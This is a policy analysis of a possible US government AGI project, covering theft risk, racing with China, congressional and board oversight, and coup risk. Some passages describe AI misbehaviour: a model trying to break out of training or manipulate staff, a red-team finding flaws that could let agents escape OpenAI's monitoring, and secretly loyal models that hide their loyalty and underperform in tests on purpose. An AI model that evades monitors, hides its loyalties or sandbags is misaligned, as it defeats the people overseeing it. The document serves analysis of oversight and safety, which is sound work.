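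These tests suggest that an attacker's budget, on which RAND's levels partly rely, is becoming a less reliable indicator of its skill, though none of them involved stealing weights from an isolated, guarded site. A criminal group might soon carry out operations that once required a state. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, which would give the project with the best model an advantage. But the theft of that model would be correspondingly worse, because the thief could remove its safeguards.

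### How the designs compare

| Design | Main security advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated companies | Several sites, so sabotage is unlikely to stop them all | A thief can choose the weakest |
| State-run | Isolation, strict vetting and counterintelligence | One very attractive target |
| Public-private | State protection for existing expert teams | Commercial services and many suppliers |
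| Allied consortium | Members can watch one another and divide the key | Staff and sites in many countries |
| Worldwide body | Fewer states with a reason to steal | Rivals are inside the project |

A state-run project, once fully built, could probably protect the technology best against foreign theft. Companies normally have to keep their models online for customers, whereas a state could disconnect its model from outside networks, though this secrecy would also make outside scrutiny harder. But a project that rented company data centres to save time would have the same security weaknesses as those centres. Strict citizenship rules might also make it hard to hire enough staff, since a senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of the researchers at frontier laboratories were born abroad.

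A public-private project could get much of the same protection by writing level 5 measures into its contracts and having intelligence agencies test them. Regulated companies could too, if the government set the standard and helped them meet it. In both cases, officials would have to enforce the rules on firms that lose money when security slows their work.

An allied consortium would have more places to defend. In 2016 a hacker broke into a small Australian subcontractor and stole about 30 gigabytes of data on military equipment, including the F-35, the fighter programme that Belfield takes as his model. The data was sensitive but unclassified, and the firm had left default passwords on some of its systems. Common standards would reduce this risk, but every member would have to apply them to its own suppliers. But a consortium could also make it harder for one member to take the AI model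 for itself, a danger that a purely national project would not address.

A worldwide project would admit some of the states most capable of stealing its secrets. They would have less reason to steal a model they already shared, but each could still want a private copy to use without the others' permission. Restricting research to a few members, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose, would restore the excluded states' motive to steal.

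## Would it be faster, and would it ease or worsen the race with China?

A government project could reach AGI sooner than American companies would and still finish with a shorter lead over China. Its speed depends on how many chips it gets and how well it uses them. Its lead also depends on how China responds. Many people care more about the lead, because a country that is well ahead can pause for some months to test its systems and fix faults without losing first place.

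### How big a national project could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could build if the government pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of national output as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and the Apollo programme took 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed full political support and looked mainly at physical limits.

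Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho also projected how many Nvidia chips American companies would buy and assumed that the project got most of them. That gave 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027 and a somewhat larger run. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the usual trend.

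The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this feasible because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. They also suggested requisitioning electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, but the Act's requisitioning authority has lapsed, so the government would have to rely on priority orders or pay the owners.

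The Apollo-sized budget in this estimate would no longer outspend the industry. Quartz reported forecasts that Amazon and three other companies would spend $600 billion to $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Some of that pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud services and sites abroad, but even half of it would exceed the Apollo figure of $244 billion. The government's main contribution would therefore be to pool chips that are now divided among rival companies.

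A total of 27 million H100 equivalents still looks attainable. If the 99 data centres that Epoch AI covers were all as efficient as xAI's Colossus 2, they would already hold about 23 million. The true total is lower because older sites are less efficient. Putting 27 million on one site would be much harder. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, it won't reach that level until mid-2029.

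The date now looks unrealistic. Berg and Ho counted three years of investment, and no such project has started. A 100-day run would have to begin by 22 September to finish by the end of 2027. A government project founded in January would therefore have less than nine months to merge the companies, gather the chips and connect the power. It could do this only with data centres that companies had already built, and it would have to switch off many of the services those data centres run for customers. Berg and Ho also acknowledge that developers usually need a series of smaller trial runs before a very large one, and these take time however much money is available.

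### What a merger would gain and lose

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling compute would give the project four or five times as much as the largest single developer has. Training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so this would bring a run of any given size forward by about a year. The gain would come only once, and after that the project's compute could grow only as fast as suppliers made new chips.

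The merged companies would also stop repeating one another's experiments and could share their secret methods. But in their Forethought paper on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson expect more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation, and they don't know whether the gain from pooling would outweigh these losses. Two teams with identical chips can progress at very different rates, because managers make thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, what data to collect and which experiments to run. With several companies, the best-run one can pull ahead. A merged project would have one management and no domestic rival to compare its progress with, so it would be harder to tell if it was doing badly.

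A rough calculation suggests that the advantage of pooling compute might last about three years. Suppose the project has 4.5 times as much compute as the leading company would have had, but bureaucracy and the loss of staff halve the rate at which its methods improve. If the company's methods would have halved the compute needed every eight months, the project's 4.5-fold advantage would halve every 16 months and be gone after about 35 months. On these assumptions, a merger would speed up AGI if AGI was a year or two away, and delay it if AGI was five years away.

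An intelligence explosion would strengthen the case for pooling. If AI did most of the research, the amount of research would depend mainly on how many chips were available to run the AI, and losing human researchers would matter less.

### Why a faster project could have a shorter lead

Hadshar and Davidson argue that speeding up could make the race less intense. If the United States moved quickly at first and built a large lead, it could slow down when AI became most dangerous, between roughly human-level systems and superintelligence. However, China might also centralise, and might do so faster and more efficiently.

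Suppose the United States needs 24 months to reach AGI and China needs 30. The table shows how the American lead changes if each country speeds up or slows down.

| Case | US, months | China, months | US lead, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country centralises | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| The US becomes 20% faster | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Both become 20% faster at once | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| The US becomes 20% faster, and China does so six months later | 20 | 26 | 6 |
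| The US merger goes badly and makes it 10% slower, while China becomes 20% faster | 26.7 | 25 | −1.7 |

If both countries speed up equally, China saves five months and the United States saves four, because the same percentage saves more time on a longer job. The lead therefore shrinks. Even a smaller Chinese speed-up would cut it below the original six months, provided it began at the start and exceeded about 15 per cent. If China matched the American speed-up later, the merger would lengthen the lead only after a delay of more than six months. All these leads assume that China cannot steal the finished model.

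The United States might not use a longer lead to pause. Hadshar and Davidson point out that politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop when it was close to succeeding. China might try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories. Their best guess is that centralising would intensify the race without making the United States much more likely to win it. They accept that they could be wrong if China lacks the chips to respond, or if the American merger is surprisingly efficient.

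A merger would more clearly reduce the race among American companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that competition puts intense pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development, but did not ask it to merge the companies. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could relieve much of the pressure between companies. They also say competition has some safety benefits, since companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

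### Whether China has a state AGI project

No public evidence from 2026 shows that China has merged its leading AI companies or put them under one director. The Chinese government supports AGI research, but analysts disagree about how important AGI is to it.

The strongest claims about China's pursuit of AGI come from American research groups. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* described AGI as a top priority within increasingly centralised planning. It cites an August 2025 government plan that ties AI to targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Under this system the state builds computing centres and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn breakthroughs into products. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the United States and China as racing to AGI, and includes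 China's national government among those pursuing it.

Part of the disagreement is about translation, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, concluded that the sceptics had the better case. One ministry had grouped AGI with the metaverse and funded "AGI" projects that aimed at data centres with only 1,024 chips. The Bank of China had promised a trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but the money also covered robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials.

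The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is stronger evidence of Beijing's interest in AGI, since it lists AGI separately from general-purpose models. But it mentions only exploring routes to AGI, and its summary leaves AGI out. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but not yet convinced that it is near and decisive. Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to require robots that learn from the physical world, an approach that suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence deliberately avoids very large language models, according to CSET. Its director has still compared the importance of its work to that of "two bombs, one satellite", China's programmes for nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

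China's AI developers are growing in number rather than merging. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported in October 2026 that three large firms from other parts of the technology industry had begun developing their own models. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, was raising at least $12 billion that month with backing from the internet company Tencent. *China’s Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism".

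ChinaTalk suggested watching for two signs of change: a radical concentration of resources and a new tone in public statements. The tone has begun to shift. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Days later Trump met President Xi Jinping and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though neither side has given much detail.

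However, official language is an incomplete guide to what Chinese companies are doing. Qian notes that the developer MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code, but the company did not present this as a step towards AGI. Chinese companies could therefore automate much of their research before the government announced any such goal.

If China has not yet centralised, it can still do so in response to an American project. It might gain more from pooling its chips than the United States would, because they are scattered among small clusters and many are underused, according to ChinaTalk. But it has fewer chips to pool. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that when MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026, the company's founder gave it 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest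 constraint. A Chinese merger might therefore produce a large initial gain and then stall for lack of chips.

### How long the lead is, and what it could buy

The six-month lead in the example is roughly realistic, though it may be too long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long models with downloadable weights take to match the best closed models that the public can use. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date, and 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

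These figures may understate the American lead. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions developers could not see. The lead could also grow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

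A lead of a few months would provide less safety than it might seem to, because delaying one training run hardly slows the research that leads to the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay the main training run for its next model by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks they will be postponed slightly longer than that, but Anthropic's other research will continue in the meantime.

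Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, researchers would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

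The waiting period could use up most of a six-month lead if only the United States adopted it. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. To gain even a 12-month lead in the example, the American project would have to become a third faster while China did not respond. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which no plausible national lead could provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

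### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Advocates assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival would have a strong reason to attack before the project succeeded. Haste would also make the developers more likely to lose control of their system, and success would give a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home.

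Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it knew the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose American leaders value a world in which both countries hold back at 60, sole control of superintelligence at 100, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If China held back and racing carried a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing would be worth 50, so the United States would do better to hold back too. If the risk were only 20 per cent, racing would be worth 80, and the United States would again be tempted to cheat.

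The best reply is that leaders may not believe the risk is high enough. In this example they would have to put it above 40 per cent, and many politicians and company executives would put it much lower. Even leaders who accepted the danger would need to know that the other side had stopped, since holding back while a rival races could mean defeat. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but improvements in training methods would be harder to detect. If Qian is right that Beijing is only curious about AGI, the argument about war is also weaker for now, although the risk of losing control remains.

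In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to stop such a project, by force if necessary. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance could steal information about the project, secretly degrade its training runs, attack its power supply or finally bomb its data centres. Each country would know this and hold back, a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly because a huge, isolated computing site, though meant to be safe from sabotage, would be easy to see and would provoke it. They do want the United States to compete in other ways, such as by making more of its own chips.

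Deterrence of this kind requires a clear line and an effective attack, and both are doubtful. Research leading to superintelligence might look much like ordinary software development until it was too late, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Destroying one training run might also achieve little. If a six-week delay to Anthropic's next run sets back its progress by only two or three days, a saboteur would have to disable much of the company's research computing power or keep attacking for months. Attacks on that scale would come close to open war between nuclear powers.

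However, the threat of sabotage can deter a government even if the sabotage might not work. If a cheap attack could disable a site for half a year, as Harris and Harris fear, a government would hesitate to put most of its AI chips there. The threat is therefore a stronger argument against a single concentrated project than against continued development at many sites. It also gives a country with a large project a reason to let rivals verify what the project is doing, so that they don't attack by mistake.

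### Which designs could move fastest

Contracts and priority orders would be the quickest to arrange but would add the least speed, since each company would keep its own chips and secrets. Only a joint venture or a takeover would bring the gain from pooling them. A joint venture would probably keep more of the researchers, though the partners could spend months bargaining over shares. A takeover could begin with an order from the president, but lawsuits and resignations might lose more time than the order saved. A national laboratory that relied on its own machines would be far slower than either. Solstice, the large computer planned for Argonne, would provide less than 1 per cent of the 27 million H100 equivalents in Berg and Ho's estimate.

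An allied consortium might fund training runs three to ten times larger, as MacAskill hopes, but if training runs grow fourfold a year, companies would reach that size on their own in about ten to twenty months. Negotiating the consortium could take just as long, since Intelsat's founders took two years to agree on terms after Congress acted. A consortium would therefore be a poor choice for a government that wanted AGI as soon as possible. It might still lengthen the lead over China more than a purely American project could, because its members could withhold chipmaking equipment.

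The worldwide laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would be slow on purpose. If China joined and kept to the ban on outside training, neither it nor the United States would need a lead to pause. If China stayed out, it could keep advancing while the members waited for proofs of safety.

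## To whom would the project answer?

A government AGI project would be accountable if someone outside it knew what it was doing, could judge whether that was safe and lawful, and had the power to stop it. Each condition is of little use without the others. A senator who learns that a training run has begun can do little if she cannot tell a dangerous test result from a routine one. A scientist who can tell the difference may be able to do no more than object. A judge could order a halt, but only if someone outside the project knew enough to ask for one.

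The secrecy that protects a project from thieves also makes it harder to oversee. The United States at first told Congress almost nothing about its secret nuclear work, and later kept one committee almost fully informed.

### What Congress knew about the bomb

In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for the Manhattan Project under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who traced the money, explains that only seven or eight lawmakers knew what the money was for. They were not equipped to judge the project, and one of them, Senator Elmer Thomas, later wrote that he had never heard of fission before the briefing. Edmondson found no real debate about the bill's contents in the record of either chamber.

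Some members of Congress noticed that something large was going on. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, described their growing impatience in a memorandum that February, when the Manhattan Project had spent $1.2 billion. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit the plutonium works at Hanford. Officials asking a House subcommittee for more money had declined to answer several questions, without objection from the subcommittee. Albert Engel, a congressman who hunted for military waste, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

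Engel eventually got a tour of Oak Ridge. Truman dropped his inquiry at the request of the secretary of war, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, and learned the full story only after he became president. Congress could have cut off the money at any time, but suspicious members did not know enough to try, and officials had asked the leaders who did know to discourage questions.

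### A committee with access to everything

The 1946 law that made atomic energy a state monopoly also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine members from each chamber of Congress, with no more than five of each nine from one party. The Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the Defense Department came under the same duty in 1954.

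The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as perhaps the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. It insisted on hearing about decisions before officials made them. It averaged about 20 staff when the law limited most committees to ten. From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit certain plans, such as sharing secret data with other countries, to the committee 30 days before carrying them out, which gave Congress a chance to block them.

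The Joint Committee thus knew about the nuclear programme, had the expertise to judge it and could stop parts of it. It mostly used this power to make the programme bigger. Its members believed in nuclear technology, and from late 1949 they pressed a cautious Commission to expand. One scholar credits them with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb.

The committee also withheld information from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the country had. He joined the Joint Committee in 1971 to get such information, and was shocked by how close its members were to the officials they oversaw. As public concern about reactor safety grew, critics called the committee a salesman for the industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

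An AGI committee could easily end up the same way. The lawmakers most eager to join would probably include many who wanted to beat China, and they would learn most of the project's secrets from the people running it. Copying the intelligence committees' right to be "fully and currently informed" would not be enough. Both committees have had that right since the 1970s, yet in 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence dysfunctional.

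Congress has also lost one of the Joint Committee's tools. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a simple resolution. Congress can still require officials to give notice and wait before acting, which leaves time to pass a law or withhold money.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a detailed plan to make a centralised American project safer. She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and on practice in fields such as nuclear regulation, aviation and car manufacturing. She does not say how many experts she interviewed, so her plan is better treated as an informed proposal than as evidence of expert consensus.

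Her priorities come first. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to make AI that is smarter than people behave as intended. It should stay able to abandon the race if the evidence is bad. And it should plan from the start for the world after AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away rivals' sovereignty. (She announces a fourth priority but sets out only these.)

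The seven features are channels for reporting danger, rules for pausing, a board with binding powers, internal audit and risk monitoring, an office for intelligence and crisis planning, a project on verifying treaties, and a plan for research done by AI.

An engineer who sees signs that a model is trying to break out of its training environment, however junior she is, could have the run stopped immediately by asking one designated colleague. That colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within the hour, the engineer would send a written justification to the audit and risk-monitoring teams. If they found the threat credible, the warning would reach the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. The board would have the final say on whether to resume. A saboteur could abuse this power, so a pause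 of more than an hour would need a senior colleague's approval.

The most urgent warnings would go straight to the president. Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt CRITIC, a system the government created in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other top officials at once. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time this intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The AGI version would have to accept messages from contractors as well as officials. The president could also order an immediate halt, but only through the designated colleague, because a data centre with no outside connections could not have a remote switch.

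Technical teams would also report about once a quarter, whenever a model showed a listed ability, and whenever "effective compute" had grown by a certain factor. Effective compute counts gains from better methods as well as from more chips. The factor that triggers new tests is two in OpenAI's safety framework, four in Anthropic's and six in Google DeepMind's. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. A factor of two would then require a report every three and a half months, and a factor of six would require one every nine months. In an intelligence explosion, quarterly reports would be far too slow, and oversight would have to rely mainly on the other triggers.

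Work would stop if a model crossed a danger threshold the project had set in advance, even if no engineer had raised an alarm. It would also stop at four checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before the project used the model for its own work, and before the model got access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

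Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely. This may be the hardest part of her plan to follow, because fear of China would pressure the board to accept weaker evidence.

For less urgent worries, she would copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for resolving technical disagreements. A panel of three, ideally experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, would have to settle the dispute, and the dissenter could appeal. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. Congress would also need to amend the whistleblower laws, which protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger". That is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe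 less likely.

Managers of a classified project would have ways to punish dissent. The main whistleblower law for contractors exempts the intelligence agencies, so it might not apply if one of them ran the project. Managers could revoke a dissenter's security clearance, and with it the job. Since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, judges have generally declined to review such decisions.

Most of the remaining features are meant to provide honest information. A special inspector general with AI expertise would audit the project's safety work. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not help decide how much risk to accept. The intelligence office would track China's progress independently of the people building AGI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. The office would also prepare for crises such as a threat of war, the theft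 of the weights or a coup from within.

The verification project could be based at a national laboratory such as Sandia. It would need less secrecy, so foreign scientists could take part. The research plan would set a hard limit on how much AI could speed up the project's own work, because a 30-fold acceleration might require 30 times as many hours of human review.

### What a president could undo

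The project's accountability depends mostly on the board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal authority to approve or refuse training runs at a new scale, as well as specified uses of a model inside the project. It would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as on-site contractors have. Its members would be civilian experts, who would leave strategy and diplomacy to others.

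Her main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which checks safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Energy Department must give the board access and answer its recommendations but can reject them, whereas an AGI board's decisions would be binding.

The nuclear board has since become a warning of how vacancies and refusals of access can weaken oversight. It had only two members by August 2025 (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025) and was down to one in October (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025). The Spokesman-Review explained that a year without the required three members would leave the board unable to make formal recommendations. In April 2026 the board complained that some officials were citing the vacancies as a reason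 not to answer its requests, although the law makes no such exception (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). In July it told Congress about eight refusals of access, including to a regular call on which weapons sites share safety lessons (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). Insurance Journal (2018) had already reported that the board's staff had trouble getting documents about Los Alamos after an earlier change of policy.

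The legal basis for an independent board has also weakened. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the same probably applies to other commissions that wield executive power. A board that could halt a government training run would very likely count as one, in which case the president could dismiss any member who voted to halt a run. Voters could not judge such a dismissal if the reasons for it were classified. This weakens the argument that the power is democratic because voters choose the president and not the experts.

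Congress can still set the board's voting rules, including quorum and supermajority requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the law required four votes out of five seats, filled or not, before any large new run, the president's party could not approve a run alone, and dismissing two members would block the run until the Senate had confirmed at least one replacement. If the law instead let runs go ahead unless the board objected, the same dismissals would remove the obstacle. However, under the four-vote rule, ordinary vacancies could also halt the project, including safety research that needed a large model.

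| Feature | What would make it hard to ignore | What the executive could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Stronger whistleblower laws | Classify a warning, or remove a clearance |
| Pauses | A law requiring the board's consent to resume | Discourage staff from asking for one |
| Board | Votes counted against all five seats | Dismiss members and nominate friendlier ones |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general created by law | Dismiss the inspector, or disregard the estimates |
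| Intelligence and crisis planning | Very little | Close the office, or choose leaders who agree |
| Treaty verification | Money that Congress reserves for it | Give it low priority |
| Limits on AI research | The board's approval | Define AI research narrowly |

The intelligence office depends most on goodwill. Hastings-Woodhouse compares it to the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered closed in March 2025. Inspectors general are also vulnerable. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice.

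In her plan, warnings go to the board, to officials in the executive branch and to the project's own teams, while the inspector general provides the main regular report to Congress. Lawmakers could therefore go months without learning of a rejected safety case, or never learn of it. A law could fix this by requiring that every board vote be reported to the intelligence committees within a day.

### Whether AGI should be secret at all

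Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks an AGI project should answer to more than a few insiders. In his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that whoever builds AGI will by default hide it for months while using it to speed up further research. Perhaps a few dozen people would then assess whether the newest systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. Nobody else could catch their mistakes. He also considers secrecy unethical, because it would leave a handful of people making decisions for everyone and make it easier for them to seize power.

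Kokotajlo once feared that openness would intensify the race. He has changed his mind, but the fear is still reasonable. Published methods would help China catch up, and even an announcement that a system worked would show rivals which goal was within reach and might provoke an attack. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a technical history of the Manhattan Project. It left out the most sensitive details, but Soviet scientists still found it useful enough to translate.

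Publishing safety tests but not weights or training methods would address much of Kokotajlo's complaint with only a modest loss of security, especially if the project also disclosed its models' abilities, rules and failures. But a good safety case may depend on details of the training, in which case outsiders who saw a redacted version would have to take its most important steps on trust.

### What two outsiders found at OpenAI

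Outside reviewers' access may matter more than their numbers. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents working inside the company. They could read the company's code, its internal documents and the monitoring system's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several new weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring, and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI later said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not verified the fixes, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026).

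This is good evidence that a few outsiders can find faults that a company's own staff missed. It is weaker evidence that companies are accountable, because OpenAI agreed to the exercise and METR had no power to make the company change anything. In a separate METR investigation of OpenAI's agents, the two days planned were too short, and the investigators depended on OpenAI to invite them back.

Independent experts with security clearances could also test a classified project. Since 1960 JASON, a group of independent scientists with clearances, has advised the US government on secret defence questions. But the Pentagon ended its main contract with JASON in 2019, and the agency that maintains nuclear weapons had to step in. Clearing new testers could also take months.

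Publication would be a bigger obstacle. METR can refuse to work for a company that insists on silence, and can tell the public why. Testers with clearances would need official permission to publish, and could face prosecution if they revealed a classified flaw that the project had refused to fix. A law could require a test every few months, let the testers choose what to examine, and require that their full report go to Congress and a summary be made public. Without such a law, the project's own officials would decide how much scrutiny to accept.

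### Who could stop each kind of project

| Design | Who outside would know | Who could judge | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated companies | Regulators, invited testers, and the press through former staff | Independent researchers | Regulators, if the law lets them |
| State-run | A few members of Congress | Cleared experts, if the project admits them | Congress, by withholding money, or a board with legal powers |
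| Public-private | Officials and the company, each watching the other | Both sides' experts | Either side, if the contract gives both a veto |
| Allied consortium | Every member government | Members' AI safety institutes | Enough members voting together |
| Worldwide body | Many governments, including rivals | Experts from members with access to the research | Depends on the voting rule |

A state-run project would be the hardest for outsiders to scrutinise, and its defenders would have to rely on Congress to make up for that. Outsiders can learn more about private companies, because staff can resign and talk, customers can test the products, and plaintiffs can demand documents in court. But without new regulation, American officials have no general power to stop a training run, so outsiders could recognise a danger and still be unable to prevent it.

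In a partnership, the company and the state could each expose the other's mistakes. They could also agree to hide them.

A US president can dismiss the members of a domestic board but not the Dutch or Japanese delegates to an allied consortium, a safeguard that no American law can provide. The delegates could check only those decisions on which their governments had a vote, and MacAskill's draft gives those governments no vote on starting or stopping a training run. The delegates would also answer to their own governments, which might keep the project secret from their parliaments. A worldwide body would add more observers, but if only a few members could enter the laboratory, most governments would still know little about its work.

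## Could such a project let a small group take power?

Congress, courts and boards can restrain a project's leaders only if other people act on these institutions' decisions. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out. Although Yoon was commander-in-chief, he needed soldiers to obey him, and the troops never removed the legislators. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 legislators had met and voted unanimously to end martial law.

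*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, refers to the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have always required. Soldiers must follow orders, officials must carry out policies and citizens must comply, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. A ruler whose AGI could do their work would no longer have to persuade them.

### How AI could replace the conspirators

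*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might use AI to seize power. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though mature democracies rarely had one. Some plotters needed only a few battalions because they kept other units from intervening, so a modern plotter would not have to automate a whole army. But the AI would have to be far more capable than it was in 2025. It would have to outperform top human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking, and control robots that could fully replace soldiers.

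A head of state could openly demand AI that obeys him. In one scenario, rising tension with a rival leads officials to rush robot soldiers into service. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. The leader could ask for this obedience without planning a coup, because he has a legitimate claim to command the army. AI could also replace civil servants who might leak or delay an improper order, and enforce laws selectively against his opponents.

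Once obedient AI had replaced most of the project's researchers, the head of the project could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to the successors they helped build, and the armed forces might eventually buy weapons that answered to him. Auditors could inspect the weapons carefully and find nothing if the project's AI was much better at hiding a loyalty than the auditors' AI was at detecting one.

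Leaders could also keep the best systems for themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Someone with sole use of that workforce could get superhuman help with winning elections, finding gaps in the constitution or hacking the army's robots. They could hide the systems' abilities by telling a secretly loyal model to do badly in tests.

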